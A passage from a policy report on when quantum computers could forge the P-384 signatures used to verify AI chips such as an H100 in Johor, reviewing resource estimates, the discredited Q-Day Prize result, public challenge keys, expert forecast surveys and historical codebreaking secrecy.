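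Waiting longer also helps an attacker whose machine can't keep a long computation free of errors, because the attacker can split the work into shorter runs. Each of Guang's 102 runs would last about three minutes at Google's speed, and the machine can start afresh between them. Measured by qubits times Toffolis, the largest run is 3.87 times smaller than Häner's single run, though all the runs together take about 26 times as much work. Guang and colleagues prove that a run which covers too few values of a and b reveals almost nothing about the key. If the total work may be at most 30 times that of Häner's single run, splitting alone can therefore shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86 when the runs are fixed in advance. The rest of their gain came from more efficient arithmetic. The underlying theorem also applies to P-384.

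A machine's speed limits how many chips an attacker can impersonate. At 1.2 hours a key, one fast machine would need about 16 months to forge signatures for a shipment of 10,000 chips. Processing keys in batches would probably shorten this, since batching in Litinski's 2023 design reduces the work from 200 million Toffoli gates a key to 50 million. A machine 100 times slower would need more than a century without batching. If the first forging machine is slow, a regime that can reject invented chips because it keeps its own list of device keys would face at most a few impersonated chips for some time.

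### The machines that exist

Using evidence up to the end of September 2026, Żarski and colleagues put current devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Google's design for breaking a 256-bit key needs at least a hundred times as many. Oratomic's figure is only a few times the number of qubits in today's largest devices.

Ivezic puts the public record for logical qubits at about 96, set by the company QuEra in January 2026. Luo's circuit for P-384 would need about 13 times that many. The gap is larger than this ratio suggests, because those 96 qubits don't have the low error rates needed for billions of Toffolis, and nobody has shown a machine that can correct errors in real time throughout such a long run. Ivezic concludes that no existing machine can run any of these circuits, and that the 835-qubit result "does not move a date."

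Sceptics can also point out that a resource estimate assumes somebody can build hundreds of thousands of qubits and keep them all working at the stated error rate, and improving the circuit doesn't make that more likely. Some of the smallest estimates reduce the number of qubits by requiring more of each one. Babbush and colleagues mention a design that would cut their attack to roughly 100,000 qubits, but each qubit would have to connect to seven others, some of them far away, which nobody has demonstrated in a superconducting device. Another design, called Pinnacle, needs ten connections per qubit and error-correcting codes for which nobody yet has an efficient decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred. Babbush and colleagues think a plain grid of 500,000 qubits is probably easier to build than either.

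This is a good reason not to predict a year by extending the falling estimates down to the size of today's machines. A drop from 500,000 qubits to 100,000 may leave the engineering just as hard. The objection is weaker against the 500,000 figure, because it assumes an error rate and four connections per qubit that are consistent with processors Google has already demonstrated. Those processors have too few qubits, and reaching the required number may take a very long time or never happen.

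### Dates and thresholds built on an estimate

Suppose an agency had set a fixed date in 2023 by assuming that the largest quantum computer would double in size every 18 months until it reached Litinski's estimate of 9 million physical qubits. With a target of 500,000 qubits, the same calculation gives a date more than six years earlier. The doubling time is invented and the two estimates are for different hardware, but the error is at least as long as the service life of an H100. An agency that sets a date this way would have to recalculate it regularly and be willing to bring it forward, which makes the date less useful to operators who planned around it.

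A capability trigger has the same problem if it is defined as a number of qubits. The best detailed design in 2020 needed about 3,150 logical qubits for P-384, according to the formula that Luo and colleagues quote for it. A treaty requiring its parties to stop trusting signatures once somebody demonstrated 3,000 logical qubits would have seemed slightly cautious at the time. The parties would now be waiting for a machine with about two and a half times as many logical qubits as Luo's circuit requires.

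A threshold based on qubit count alone could also be met too early. A company might announce a machine with 1,300 logical qubits that fail once in a million steps, but it couldn't complete even a thousandth of the computation. Luo's circuit for P-384 has about 7 trillion places where an error could occur, and Schrottenloher's faster one has about 600 billion. A sensible threshold would therefore have to combine the number of qubits with an error rate and the length of run the machine can sustain. Guang's short runs show that the required length can also fall.

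A threshold would therefore need to follow the best published design, with a margin for unpublished ones. For logical qubits, the margin may not need to be very large. Storing a P-384 point in the obvious way takes 768 logical qubits, and Luo's figure of 1,219 is already fairly close to that. Ivezic points out, however, that a circuit can compress the point or avoid storing it. No comparable baseline exists for physical qubits, which account for most of the reduction since 2022.

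## Public demonstrations of quantum attacks on elliptic curves

A regime could use a broken key as its trigger instead of a hardware threshold. If somebody publishes a private key d, any laptop can check that dG equals the public key Q, so the agency that monitors the H100 in Johor needn't understand the machine that found d or trust its owner. For a full-size P-384 key, it wouldn't matter whether the attacker used a quantum computer or a new method on an ordinary one, since either would let them forge the chip's answers.

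A trigger that waits for someone to publish a broken P-384 key gives no warning, because nobody can do that before forging is possible. To get warning, the agency would have to watch for breaks of smaller keys. Ordinary computers can break those too, so the agency would also have to find out how each key was broken, and recent claims show how hard that is.

### The keys attacked so far

Steve Tippeconnic's *Breaking a 5-Bit Elliptic Curve Key using a 133-Qubit Quantum Computer* (July 2025) reported using one of IBM's processors to run a Shor-style attack on a 5-bit key. Such a key has only 32 possible values, and he found the right one among the top 100 results. A list of 100 random guesses would include it about 96% of the time. The circuit was more than 67,000 layers deep, far too deep for a machine without error correction. It also did its arithmetic on whole numbers modulo 32, apparently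 instead of on the coordinates of curve points, which would leave out the part of a real attack that requires the most computation.

Project Eleven, a startup that sells tools for moving to post-quantum cryptography, was already offering the Q-Day Prize of one bitcoin for breaking the largest key with Shor's algorithm on an existing quantum computer. In April 2026 it gave the prize to Giancarlo Lelli, who had attacked a 15-bit key on IBM hardware. The company called this a 512-fold jump over the previous public demonstration, which implies that the earlier record was 6 bits.

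The result was discredited within hours. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, Yuval Adam took Lelli's published code, replaced the IBM machine with an ordinary Linux computer's random number generator, and recovered the key in a comparable number of attempts. Jonas Schnelli, a former maintainer of Bitcoin's main software, said he had reproduced the result in about 20 lines of Python.

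Random numbers can recover the key because an ordinary computer checks every candidate for d that the quantum computer yields. If the quantum computer is so noisy that its output is random, the candidates are random guesses, but the check still identifies the correct one if it is among them. A 15-bit key has about 33,000 possible values, so 100,000 random guesses include the right one about 95% of the time. Lelli warned in the notes that noise alone could recover the key when there were many more runs than possible keys.

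Craig Gidney, who worked on Google's March estimate, had warned the organisers about this a year earlier, when they invited him to enter. He had already joked about it on April Fools' Day 2025 by "factoring" every number up to 255 with a quantum computer and showing that a random number generator did it just as quickly. In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, Gidney (2026) found nothing wrong with Lelli's circuit but pointed out that the submission would have given the same result in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed. Gate error rates have since fallen from around 10% to around 0.1%, but the prize did not measure that progress. By the next day the organisers had accepted his criticism and asked for better ideas.

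The same month, the GitHub user geoAlpine reported in *ai-quantum-cryptanalysis* that an AI agent had recovered a larger key, of 22 bits, on IBM hardware. Nobody seems to have checked the result independently. About 13 million random guesses would usually find a key of that size.

If a treaty had required its parties to stop trusting signatures once somebody broke a 15-bit key on a quantum computer, the prize-winning result would have triggered that requirement. The agency would then have rejected sound answers from Johor because of a result that a laptop can reproduce with random numbers.

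### Tests for a real demonstration

Quantum factoring records have similar problems. In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer* (2025), Gutmann and Neuhaus matched the published records with a VIC-20 from 1981, an abacus and a dog. One trick they criticise is choosing a number whose two factors are close together. The factors of 10,403, for example, are 101 and 103, which anyone can find by taking the square root, just under 102, and trying the odd numbers on either side. Real RSA keys are not built from such numbers. *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes another trick, in which an ordinary computer turns the problem into one that suits a physics experiment.

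Experts disagree on the largest number that a quantum computer has legitimately factored. Schneier on Security gives it as 35. Gidney (2025) wrote in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* that nobody had got past 15, which a quantum computer factored in 2001. Fifteen is unusually easy to factor because it is one less than 16, so multiplying by 2 or 4 modulo 15 only rotates the bits. Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) reports that, by Gidney's count, factoring 15 takes 21 gates that link two qubits and factoring 21 takes 2,405.

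The size of the record is therefore weak evidence of what the machine can do. John D. Cook's *Extrapolating quantum factoring* (2025) takes 15 and 21 as the record factorizations a decade apart, a growth of half a bit, and calculates that at this rate RSA keys would be safe for another 20,000 years. An agency that relied on such records could be reassured by this trend or alarmed by the Q-Day Prize, in both cases without good reason.

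Adam's test is the simplest way to show that a supposedly quantum result is classical. The experimenter replaces the quantum computer's output with random numbers, changes nothing else, and checks whether the method still works. If it does, the quantum computer contributed nothing. Gidney considers this ordinary good practice, since a careful experimenter checks that a result disappears when its supposed cause is removed.

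A finer version of this test compares the output statistically with chance. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) counted how often measurements landed where Shor's algorithm predicts peaks, and compared that with how often random output would. The excess was clear when factoring 15 and 21 but only modest for 35, where it depended heavily on a parameter the experimenters chose. They concluded that they were near the practical limit of the device. This is a more believable account of what machines without error correction can do than the claim that one broke a 15-bit key.

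Neither test would detect someone who already knew the answer and built it into the circuit. The judges therefore have to choose the key themselves, or generate it by a public procedure, and inspect the circuit and any preparatory work done on ordinary computers. They should also require error correction, because attacks on large keys can't work without it and circuits that omit it need different resources. The judges shouldn't gain from a positive result. Project Eleven, which sells protection against the attack, chose the judges and announced the winner of its own prize.

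### Challenge keys that nobody holds

*Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) offers a better set of targets, with 20 challenges on curves of the same form as Bitcoin's, y² = x³ + 7. Their sizes are 6, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 bits, then every 16 bits from 48 to 256. Whoever makes an ordinary key pair knows the answer, so these challenges are meant to give two points without anyone having picked the number that connects them.

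For each size, they search for a prime p such that the number of points on the curve modulo p is also prime. They then hash the word "Quantum" with SHA-256 and reduce the hash modulo p to get a horizontal coordinate. If the curve has no point there, they add one to the coordinate until it does, and a fixed rule chooses between the two possible vertical coordinates. The word "Challenge" gives a second point in the same way. Because the number of points is prime, adding either point to itself repeatedly reaches every point on the curve, so exactly one number κ below that prime satisfies P = κQ, where P and Q are the two points. Anybody can repeat the procedure and confirm that it left no room to plant a known κ.

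Anyone can still calculate κ for the smaller challenges without a quantum computer. The 6-bit curve has only 31 points and can be solved by hand. Teams have solved a 112-bit problem on PlayStation 3 consoles and, with graphics processors, puzzles in which the key lay in a 129-bit range. A correct answer to the 32-bit challenge therefore proves nothing about quantum computers unless it passes the tests above. The 160-bit challenge would take an ordinary computer tens of thousands of times as much work as the 129-bit puzzle, so a correct answer would itself be strong evidence of a quantum attack.

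Dallaire-Demers and colleagues single out three of the sizes. They would count the 6-bit challenge as a milestone if it were solved with a complete, error-corrected run of Shor's algorithm, which they say nobody has yet done on a curve of this kind. They call 160 bits a natural intermediate step and 256 bits the most economically important size, because the 256-bit challenge uses Bitcoin's actual curve. They advise finishing the move to post-quantum signatures before quantum computers can break keys of 160 to 256 bits, and think a 256-bit break is plausible between 2027 and 2033. The list has no 384-bit challenge, but a regime could apply the same recipe to P-384 and could offer a reward for the answer.

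### How much warning a small break gives

The time between breaking a small key, such as a 32-bit one, and forging a P-384 signature depends on how much larger a machine the forgery needs. A 384-bit key is 12 times as long as a 32-bit key. By the scaling already used for P-384, attacking it takes about 12 times as many logical qubits and has about 21,000 times as many chances for an error.

That sounds like an enormous step, but error correction makes it fairly cheap. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues use the standard approximation for the surface code,

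logical error rate ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate and d is the width of the grid that holds one logical qubit. With p at 0.001, widening the grid by two makes errors ten times rarer. Going from a 32-bit key to P-384 means widening it from about 16 to about 25, which makes its area about 2.4 times as large. Together with the 12-fold increase in logical qubits, the machine needs roughly 30 times as many physical qubits.

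The table below converts these ratios into time at two paces. The slower is the invented doubling every 18 months from the earlier example. The faster is IonQ's roadmap, which Dallaire-Demers and colleagues list as growing from 100 physical qubits in 2025 to 2 million in 2030. The times are illustrations and assume that someone announces each break as soon as it is possible.

| Key broken | Growth in physical qubits still needed for P-384 | Warning at the slower pace | Warning at the faster pace |
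|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 30 times | 7 years | 1.7 years |
| 160 bits | 3 times | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| 256 bits | 1.7 times | 1.1 years | 3 months |

A trigger at 32 bits could make the agency reject seven years of good answers from Johor, or leave it less than the two years it might need to arrange inspections. A trigger at 160 bits would make the agency reject fewer good answers, but at the faster pace it would have only months to respond.

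Babbush and colleagues reject the assumption of steady growth behind both columns. They compare quantum computing to the early car industry, when manufacturers were still trying steam, batteries and petrol. Gradual measures such as miles per gallon became useful only after one design had become dominant. Quantum companies are still trying several kinds of qubit, and at this stage progress comes in jumps, for example when a builder gets error rates low enough for error correction to work or finds a way to link separate modules. A builder that solves all such problems before its machine is large enough to break a 32-bit key may be able to break a 256-bit key soon after the 32-bit one.

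They also don't expect the leading teams to publish attacks that use their best machines and algorithms, so they think a public break of a 32-bit key should be treated less as an early warning than as a possible sign that the move to post-quantum cryptography has already failed.

Neutral-atom computers show how the size of the keys broken in public might jump suddenly. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have demonstrated error-corrected operations below the error-correction threshold, computation on hundreds of atoms, and traps that hold more than 6,000 atoms. If a team combined these separate achievements in one machine, outsiders who followed only the size of broken keys might see no progress for years and then a great deal at once.

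Dallaire-Demers and colleagues concede that progress can be abrupt and that a team may keep its results secret. They call their challenges imperfect canaries, but still the best early warning that the public can maintain and audit. Observers are more likely to see progress in steps, however, if they track the machines as well as the keys. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms*, Herman, Jin and Mayer (2026) ran complete algorithms, though not Shor's, on Quantinuum's trapped-ion processors. Their largest circuit used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones and still did better than random. With up to 8 logical qubits, the error-corrected circuits performed about as well as uncorrected ones, so error correction was only beginning to offset its own overhead.

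Governments are also publicly funding intermediate machines. Ivezic (2026) reports in *DOE $215M Q Competition* that the US Department of Energy is offering $215 million for systems with at least 100 logical qubits by 2028. The Google team's circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the key, so 100 would be almost enough for the 24-bit challenge if the machine could also run about 74,000 Toffoli gates without an error. By comparison, Herman and colleagues' 8-qubit circuits contained nine of the simpler gates from which engineers build Toffolis.

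Babbush and colleagues are probably right that broken keys are a poor warning. But a company that depends on investors and public money will probably announce a 100-qubit machine whether or not anybody uses it to attack a key, so somebody who follows the hardware may not be surprised by the first forging machine. A state could build one in secret because it doesn't need investors.

### Could DARPA certify a trigger?

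If the hardware gives the better warning, someone has to check its builders' claims. The US defence research agency DARPA started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to determine whether any company can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than they cost. Companies describe their designs in Stage A and submit detailed development plans in Stage B. An independent team tests the hardware in Stage C. DARPA moved a first group of companies into Stage B in November 2025, and that stage is planned to last a year.

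Reviewers of this kind see designs and test data that companies don't publish, so they could notice that a builder had solved its scaling problems long before anyone broke a 32-bit key. Babbush and colleagues think the challenge keys would fail to give that warning. But DARPA is asking whether a machine would be worth its cost. A machine could pass that test through its use in chemistry and still be unable to run Shor's algorithm on P-384, while another could fail it and still forge signatures at a cost that only an intelligence agency would pay. A favourable review in Stage B also means only that a plan is credible, so a regime that stopped trusting signatures at that point might act years too early.

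For American export controls, the US government could ask DARPA to add a specific finding about P-384, and the agency that checks the H100 in Johor could act on it. A treaty between rivals is harder because the other side has no reason to trust a branch of the US military, which might say nothing if it learned that an American company could forge signatures. DARPA also can't inspect a Chinese state laboratory.

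A challenge key would reduce the need for trust. On the morning of a test, inspectors from both sides could agree on a new phrase, hash it to get two points on a 160-bit curve, and ask the builder for κ, the discrete logarithm that relates them. Everyone could check the answer, and nobody could have computed it in advance. But the test works only if the builder wants to pass, and a state that planned to fake its chips' answers would have strong reason to fail deliberately or stay away.

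## Expert surveys of when such a machine will exist

A regime that sets a fixed date needs a forecast of when somebody will build a forging machine. The best-known forecasts come from a survey that Mosca and Piani have run since 2019 through their company, evolutionQ, for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk. The 2025 edition, published in March 2026 and based on answers from 26 experts, gives a 28–49% chance of a CRQC within 10 years and a 51–70% chance within 15. These are the figures applied earlier to the H100's service life.

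### How 26 answers become a percentage

In every edition, Mosca and Piani have asked experts the same main question: how likely is it that somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number, and so break RSA-2048, in less than 24 hours? The experts answer for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, picking one of seven probability ranges each time. Mosca and Piani made the ranges narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because, when the possible harm is severe, a rise from under 1% to a few per cent matters more to a risk manager than a rise from just under 30% to just over it.

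The table below gives the ten-year answers in the 2025 edition, calculated from totals in a review by Ivezic. The first row combines two ranges that meet at 1%.

| Answer for the next 10 years | Range | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely or very unlikely | 0–5% | 7 |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | 6 |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 30–70% | 7 |
| Likely | 70–95% | 4 |
| Very likely | 95–99% | 1 |
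| Extremely likely | 99–100% | 1 |

An expert who picks "unlikely" may mean 6% or 29%, so Mosca and Piani calculate two averages. The low average uses the bottom of each expert's chosen range, and the high average uses the top. They call the low average pessimistic and the high one optimistic, as someone who wants a quantum computer would. For an agency that fears forgery, the high average is the pessimistic one.

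For the low average, the sum is 6 × 5 + 7 × 30 + 4 × 70 + 95 + 99 = 714, and the seven experts in the first row add at most 7. Dividing by 26 gives 28%. For the high average, the sum is 6 × 30 + 7 × 70 + 4 × 95 + 99 + 100 = 1,249, and the first row adds between 7 and 35. Dividing by 26 gives about 49%.

The gap between 28% and 49% therefore comes entirely from the width of the ranges and isn't a margin of error. The experts disagree by far more than this gap. Seven put the chance within ten years at 5% at most, while six put it above 70%.

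The experts agree more about the distant future. For a CRQC within 15 years, 18 of the 26 chose the middle likelihood range or a higher one. For 20 years, 24 did, and nearly half the panel chose "extremely likely". In the 2024 edition, 18 of the 32 experts thought a CRQC within five years extremely unlikely. That edition's high average for five years was 14%, and the low average, calculated from its published counts, was about 5%.

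Some experts added comments to their estimates. One respondent in 2024 put the odds of such a machine within ten years near zero but thought progress might accelerate very suddenly. Another never put the odds above 50%, reasoning that within 20 to 25 years researchers will either have built the machine or found out what prevents it.

### Changes from year to year

The high ten-year average rose from 27% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, according to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*. It reached 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. The low ten-year average rose from 19% in 2024 to 28% in 2025. Ivezic gives the 2024 range as 14–34%, but the 14% is that edition's high five-year average, not its low ten-year average.

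The rise hasn't been steady since 2019. According to Ivezic, the 2019 to 2021 editions gave higher chances of a CRQC by the mid-2030s, before a dip in 2022 and 2023. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to lower expectations after the pandemic, when venture capital became scarcer and some research programmes paused. An agency that took its date from the survey would have had reason to postpone it during the dip and bring it forward again afterwards.

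Mosca and Piani themselves urge caution about such trends, because the panel is small, its membership changes, and its members choose from wide ranges. The panel has also shrunk, from nearly fifty experts in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2021* (Mosca and Piani, 2022) to 37 in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025.

An expert who moves from "unlikely" to the middle range raises the high average by 40/26, or about 1.5 points, so it would take ten such moves to explain the 15-point rise in 2025. This doesn't quite support Ivezic's argument that, with so few people surveyed, two or three experts who change their answers can cause a headline-grabbing jump.

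Changes in who answers could matter more. In 2024, 15 of the 32 experts put the ten-year chance below 5%. If six of those 15 had dropped out and everybody else had repeated their answers, the high average would have risen from 34% to about 41%. That would account for almost half of the jump, though nothing suggests that it happened.

### Who answers, and about which key

Mosca and Piani invite experts to their survey from a list of more than a hundred. In 2024 some didn't reply, and others declined because they had no time or their employers' policies didn't allow it. People who work on an unannounced machine are probably the least free to answer.

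The 2025 panel had twelve members in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania. None worked in China, although some members of the 2024 panel had. Mosca and Piani asked in 2024 who would lead the field in five years, and 13 of the 21 who answered thought China would possibly or probably be among the leaders. For a treaty with China, the machine that matters most is one China might build, and the 2025 survey has only outsiders' estimates of when that could happen. Adding a few Chinese academics would help only if they knew about their government's secret work and could discuss it.

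The authors also declare a commercial interest. EvolutionQ sells quantum-safe products and services, so it benefits when readers are worried. But the experts supply the probabilities, and anybody can check the averages against the published counts, so the interest is more likely to affect whom the authors invite and how they word their conclusions. For example, they write that many organisations may already face an intolerable risk, a conclusion that depends on how much risk an organisation can tolerate as well as on the survey.

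Another common objection is that the survey covers the wrong key. In *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, David Shaw, chief analyst at the research firm GQI, calls the long focus on RSA-2048 misguided, because recent work suggests that quantum computers will break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys much earlier. Ivezic makes the same point and estimates that breaking such a key takes roughly half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA.

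This objection is strong for Bitcoin but much weaker for AI chips. Scaling Google's design up to P-384 gives 750,000 to a million physical qubits. Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA-2048, which the experts knew about when they answered, is just under a million, so RSA-2048 happens to be a reasonable stand-in for the chip's key. The survey's 24-hour limit is a bigger problem, because a smuggler who wants the key of the H100 in Johor can wait for weeks. A machine too slow to count in the survey could still forge the chip's answers.

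The experts also answered before the results of early 2026, so they hadn't seen Google's circuits, Oratomic's 10,000-qubit design, or the Pinnacle design, which would break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits under aggressive assumptions. Ivezic, who runs a consultancy that offers a method for tracking engineering measurements, concludes that opinions lag behind a fast-moving field and that people should track such measurements instead. Measurements help track progress, but they can't replace the survey here, because an agency can know how large a machine has to be without knowing when somebody will build it.

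How much the new results should change the forecast depends on which of them prove practical. Google's result makes little difference for P-384, since the required machine size is close to what the experts already assumed for RSA. A working design that needed ten times fewer qubits would bring the date forward by five years if the largest machines doubled in size every 18 months, the hypothetical pace used earlier. The 2025 percentages are probably too low, but by an unknown amount, because such designs depend on hardware or decoders that nobody has demonstrated.

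### Research in secret

The 2025 edition also asked how far "under the radar" research by state-backed laboratories, companies that keep their work quiet, or criminals could shift the timeline. According to Ivezic, a majority of the 22 experts who answered thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and six of them (27%) chose more than three years. Mosca and Piani warn that outsiders wouldn't see a covert success, and they consider it safer to assume the threat is closer than open publications suggest.

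These answers estimate how large the effect could be, not the probability that a secret programme is ahead. Most respondents probably have no access to such a programme. Two years is best treated as an informed guess and compared with how long governments have kept earlier codebreaking secret.

Even a guess helps in choosing between the two rules. Suppose a state builds a forging machine two years before any company announces one, and the agency relies on such announcements for its capability trigger. During that two-year detection lag, the state could fake about 100 weekly answers from the H100 in Johor. The agency can allow for the lag under a fixed-date rule by choosing an earlier date, but it can't do so under a trigger, because the announcement it would count back from comes too late.

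A trigger based on an earlier public milestone might give enough warning, but the experts don't agree on one. In 2024 Mosca and Piani asked them which experiment would convincingly show that somebody can build a CRQC. Most wanted progress in error correction but differed on the details. Daniel Gottesman of the University of Maryland wanted error-corrected circuits to have clearly lower error rates than uncorrected ones, whichever circuits the experimenters compare. Nicolas Menicucci of RMIT University named a different target for each kind of hardware. For superconducting machines he suggested error rates below 1% and quantum links between at least three cryostats, the refrigerators that hold the chips, though he said he had made up the specific numbers.

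### Forecasts made in other ways

Government bodies give dates similar to the survey's. According to Ivezic, a quantum hardware study by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) expects a CRQC within 15 years, and possibly within 10 if a more efficient family of error-correcting codes advances. In June 2025 the US Government Accountability Office put such a machine 10 to 20 years away. *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report* strongly disputes that estimate and predicts an earlier date. Bill Coish, a McGill University physicist who took part in the 2025 survey, regards the remaining obstacles as mainly engineering problems and thinks RSA will probably be broken within 15 to 20 years.

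The earliest dates come from companies. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* projects that quantum computers will be able to break RSA-2048 by 2030. Project Eleven (2026), the company behind the Q-Day Prize, models a baseline of 2033, with alternative scenarios of 2030 and 2042. Forrester sells advice and Project Eleven sells post-quantum tools, so both have reason to prefer early dates. Project Eleven's model is also newer than the survey and includes the Google and Oratomic estimates, which could explain part of the difference. The company invites others to put their own assumptions into the model, but it announced the three dates without probabilities, so an agency can't tell which date would leave it with, say, a 10% risk.

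Extrapolating from past hardware tends to give later dates than expert surveys do. In 2020 Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the growth of superconducting quantum computers to estimate when one could break RSA-2048. They described their result as broadly comparable to the 2019 survey but more pessimistic, meaning later. Mosca and Piani caution that the field is young, so the trend covers only a short period.

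*Quantum Horizon* uses a simulation to combine the expert surveys, which centre on 2038 to 2040, with a physics model that centres on 2052. The model assumes that the best device's number of physical qubits doubles every 1 to 2.5 years while the number needed for an attack falls, and it adds a delay before the hardware is ready. With equal weight on the surveys and the model, the median is near 2046. That year falls in a trough between the two peaks, so an agency that planned around it would be using a date that is not especially likely under either method.

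The weighting matters most for the early years, which a cautious agency cares about most. Raising the weight on the surveys from a quarter to three quarters raises the chance of a break by 2035 from about 8% to 24%. If the forecast is a simple weighted mixture, the chance is about 32% based on the surveys alone and almost zero based on the physics model alone. The surveys seem the better guide for an early date, because a model of steady doubling nearly rules out sudden jumps, and Babbush and colleagues and some of the surveyed experts expect progress to come in jumps at this stage.

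### From a percentage to a date

To turn a forecast into a fixed date, the agency first decides what chance it will tolerate that somebody can forge signatures before the date. It finds the year in which the forecast reaches that chance and then subtracts a covert lead, an allowance for how far a secret machine may be ahead of public ones. If F(t) is the probability that the machine exists within t years, p the tolerated chance and L the covert lead, the agency should stop trusting signatures after

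F⁻¹(p) − L years.

An agency that used the 2024 edition and tolerated a 20% chance would have got two different dates. The high average was 14% at 5 years and 34% at 10, a rise of four points a year, so it reached 20% after 6.5 years, or in mid-2031 counting from the end of 2024. The low average was 19% at 10 years and 39% at 15, so it reached 20% in early 2035. Allowing for a covert lead of two years moves the dates to mid-2029 and early 2033. They are almost four years apart, although both are based on the same answers from the same experts.

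For the 2025 edition, the agency can take the two curves already used for the H100's service life and read them the other way, from a chance to a year. This formula reproduces them:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/b)^k).

For the low averages, b is 17.9 and k is 1.91, and for the high averages, b is 13.2 and k is 1.43. The table gives the calendar year in which each curve reaches the tolerated chance, with time counted from the end of 2025.

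| Tolerated chance | High average | Low average | High average, two-year covert lead | Low average, two-year covert lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2027 | 2029 | 2025 | 2027 |
| 10% | 2028 | 2031 | 2026 | 2029 |
| 20% | 2030 | 2034 | 2028 | 2032 |
| 50% | 2036 | 2040 | 2034 | 2038 |

The tolerance has the largest effect on the date. Raising it from 5% to 50% moves the date by about nine years on the high average and eleven on the low one. Quantum experts can't choose the tolerance for the agency, because it depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Switching between the high and low averages moves the date by two years at a tolerance of 5% and by more than four at 50%. At a tolerance of 20%, using the 2025 edition instead of the 2024 one brings the date forward by only about a year, even though the ten-year averages rose sharply.

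Ivezic considers the debate over 28% or 49% irrelevant in practice, since either figure is high enough to require action now. He is right about a company that has to start replacing its encryption, but the difference matters to the agency because three or four years is at least half the service life assumed for an H100.

For the proposed cutoff of 1 January 2034, a covert lead of two years raises the chance that a CRQC comes first from 19–39% to 28–49%. The survey question covers unannounced machines too, so some experts may already have allowed for secrecy when they answered. If they did, the second range is too high.

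The earliest dates in the table are the least reliable. At a tolerance of 10%, with the high average and a two-year lead, the agency should have stopped trusting signatures in 2026. This date comes from extending the curve below the 10-year figure, where a few experts have a large influence. In the 2024 edition, three of the 32 experts account for about half of the high five-year average of 14%. A 2026 date would be right only if someone already had a secret machine with at least a hundred times as many qubits as any public one, or a working version of one of the smaller designs that nobody has publicly built.

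## The record of secret codebreaking and the signs of a hidden quantum computer

The surveyed experts guess that secret research could shift the timeline by two years or more. That is modest compared with the history of codebreaking, in which governments have several times kept a broken cipher or a new method secret for decades.

### How long earlier secrets lasted

The breaking of Enigma, the German military's cipher machine, is the closest precedent for a hidden quantum computer, because the secret included machinery as well as ideas. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and passed their methods to Britain and France in 1939. At its peak, the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park had about 9,000 staff and some 200 purpose-built machines. German officers investigated suspicious losses more than once and concluded each time that Enigma was safe. The public learned that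 it had been broken in 1974, when the former intelligence officer F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*, although little-noticed accounts had appeared earlier in Polish and French.

Soviet intelligence found out during the war that Britain was breaking German ciphers, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, was passing it decrypted messages. The Soviets also kept this secret. One party to a treaty might likewise know about a rival's quantum computer and keep quiet to protect its spy.

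In the other early cases, the secret was an idea. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis showed in 1970 that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it, essentially the method that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published as RSA in 1977. GCHQ kept both results secret until 1997.

In 1974 IBM's designers of DES, a former US encryption standard, knew about differential cryptanalysis, which recovers a key by tracing how small differences between messages pass through a cipher. They made DES resistant to it and kept the method secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The unexplained choices in the design of DES made the cipher stronger, but many of the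 outsiders who noticed them in the 1970s suspected a back door.

| Secret | Insiders had it by | Outsiders knew the method after | Outsiders knew who had it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's reading of Enigma | 1940 | 34 years | 34 years |
| RSA encryption at GCHQ | 1973 | 4 years | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA | 1974 | 16 years | 20 years |
| Flame's method for forging a signature | February 2010 or earlier | About 2 years | No government has admitted it |

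The method for forging signatures with a quantum computer has been public since 1994, so only the machine could be secret. If its owner stays silent and nobody leaks, the public will learn that such machines exist when a second builder announces one, much as it learned of RSA from three academics rather than from GCHQ. The detection lag is then the secret builder's lead over the first open one, however long the owner could have kept quiet.

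The four cases show that long lags happen, but they are too few and too unrepresentative to establish the average lag or how often long ones occur. The table can include only secrets that came out, so it would miss a cipher that an agency broke in 2010 and still reads today, even though that lag is already longer than Flame's. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because historians write about the secrets that lasted and nobody keeps a list of those that leaked within a month.

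### Flame's forged Microsoft signature

Flame, espionage malware that targeted the Middle East, is the most relevant case because its makers forged a signature. It spread within a network by posing as a Windows Update security patch. Windows accepted the patch because it carried a valid signature that appeared to come from Microsoft.

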